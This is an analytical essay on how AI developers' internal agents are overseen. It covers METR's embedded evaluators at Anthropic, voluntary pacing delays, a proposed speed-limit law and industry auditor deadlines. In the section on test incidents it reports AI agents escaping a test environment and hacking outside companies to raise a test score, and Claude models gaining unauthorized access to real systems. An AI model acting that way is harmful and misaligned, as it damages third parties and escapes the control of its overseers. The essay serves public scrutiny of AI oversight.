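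METR's criticism has affected Anthropic's documents before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected the company to update the public version. It is harder to tell whether such criticism affects what agents are allowed to do. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and had updated it since its previous risk report. It also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, while METR could only publish its disagreement.

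### Inside the building without a veto

On October 15, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Greater access can leave the public with less evidence to check. In October, METR had seen less, and Anthropic let it publish everything it wrote. For the November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR saw more, and it could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it would also apply if the company only wanted to protect its lead.

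Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. If Anthropic refuses to cooperate, METR can publish a complaint or leave, but it can't call on the law as a bank supervisor can.

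Gyges wrote this in September, before the new access began, and dismissed METR's usefulness too quickly. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the November assessment but no payment, so Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee. But the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Although a team that size can test an argument about risk, it can't watch everything the agents do.

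METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part voluntarily, so the least careful developers could have stayed out.

### Tests that broke into real companies

Accidents in testing provide some of the clearest evidence of how developers oversee their agents. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Developers can respond to a failure with measures much more expensive than Amazon's extra peer reviews. OpenAI may have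 responded this strongly partly because the victims were other companies, which were unlikely to ignore a break-in once they knew of it.

Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. In each case, a configuration error had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while assembling records for METR, and discovered a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

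METR did not need the power to refuse to have this effect. Anthropic's staff looked more carefully because someone else was about to look. However, the fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company that knows as much about these risks as anyone.

Like Amazon with Kiro, Anthropic had to choose between blaming "user error" and "AI error." According to Calvin, it told Congress that the incidents were best explained by the configuration error, not by misaligned goals, but later retreated from that position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This fuller explanation is more useful because fixing the configuration wouldn't correct the faults in the models.

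### What competition rewards

Suppose two developers are deciding whether to wait before letting a new model work on its successor. If both wait, each earns $10 billion. If neither does, accidents reduce this to $8 billion each. If only one waits, it falls behind and earns $6 billion while its rival earns $12 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in Axios's headline, because each developer earns more by not waiting, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with $8 billion instead of the $10 billion they would each earn if both waited.

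If customers and job candidates reward a company that waits, and the reward is worth more than $2 billion, both companies will wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such rewards are strong and calls the result a "race to the top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

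Amodei has an obvious interest in this story. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that candidates may praise whatever they think will help them fit in at Anthropic. Mowshowitz also objects that leading a race to the top means racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes others to go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

A more basic problem with relying on reputation is that customers can see how a company releases a product but not how much authority its agents have internally. A developer could delay a public release and earn praise for it while using the same model for research. Developers can gain a better reputation for restraining internal agents only if someone discloses what those agents are allowed to do.

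It is hard to tell what investors want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and argues that the industry shouldn't police itself. Investors in a company that is expected to grow have reason to dislike delay. Yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay in pre-training. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter.

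### More than 1,100 employees ask for a brake

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its breach, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

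The letter is good evidence that people who understand these systems are worried. It also suggests that they don't think their employers can slow down alone, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. But it doesn't ask any company to take authority away from an agent now, so OpenAI could endorse it without changing anything. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's endorsement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

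The signatories have some power as employees, because developers compete fiercely for them and they could refuse to work on a system they thought unsafe. But they don't use the letter to organize a refusal. The companies appoint and pay every signatory, and many senior signatories would gain from faster progress if they own shares.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

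The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days and says it may lengthen the wait over time.

Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one, and researchers keep using the old model while they wait to use the new one. In 14 days they do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back 2.8 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would set them back 12 to 18 days. If the new model made research twice as fast, the 14-day wait would set them back 7 days, and the 60-to-90-day wait 30 to 45 days. The same wait therefore delays research more as models get stronger, so developers are most likely to drop a voluntary wait when it would matter most.

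Waiting also does little unless someone uses the time to look for problems. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so even a 90-day wait would have ended long before then.

Under Anthropic's own policy, its executives can refuse to let a model start work early. The board appoints those executives, and shareholders ultimately pay them. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to the government, which is a much bigger change. Officials' pay wouldn't fall if Anthropic's research slowed down, though they might have political reasons to favor or punish a company.

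PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's independent center for AI standards to report informally to a White House office. Even an inspector with legal powers would be a weak check if an administration that wants fast progress could use such an arrangement to dictate the inspector's findings.

Congress may consider the idea soon. Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, have called for a bill but could face a cool response from the White House, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

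### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for example through rules that keep competitors out.

Large developers could benefit in this way. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a rival with $100 million would spend 20%. A waiting period could also protect the leader, because competitors with stronger new models would have to wait too.

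But other parts of the plan would do little to help a company capture its regulators. The leading company has the most powerful internal models, so it gives up the most research by not using them. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules. A company seeking legal protection would normally ask for the opposite. The charge of capture fits Anthropic's earlier draft bill better, because that bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

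A proposal made out of self-interest can still be a good one. A sensible test is whether the law would let someone tell Anthropic no, without giving Anthropic any say in choosing that person.

### Auditors by the end of December

The White House got the most specific promises so far in December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted deadlines. The six companies had signed an accord with President Trump in September that gave no dates. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

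| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

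These promises will probably have the most effect at companies that don't already have such a team or auditor. Setting a date also makes failure easy to see, at least for the first two items. But the commitments are voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and learn nothing from the audit until after it had given its agents much more authority.

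None of the promises gives the new people power to refuse. The safety team's job is to monitor projects, and its members will work for the executives in charge of those projects. The company also hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be agreeable. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under laws and professional standards that don't yet exist for AI.

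The board committee could become the most useful of the promises, though it looks like the weakest because the companies only "aim" to hold a meeting. Directors can overrule a chief executive, which neither METR nor a safety team can do. If the committee chose the auditor, set the fee and had to approve any large increase in what internal agents may do, the auditor's doubts would reach people able to act on them. The directors would still answer to shareholders who want the next model soon.
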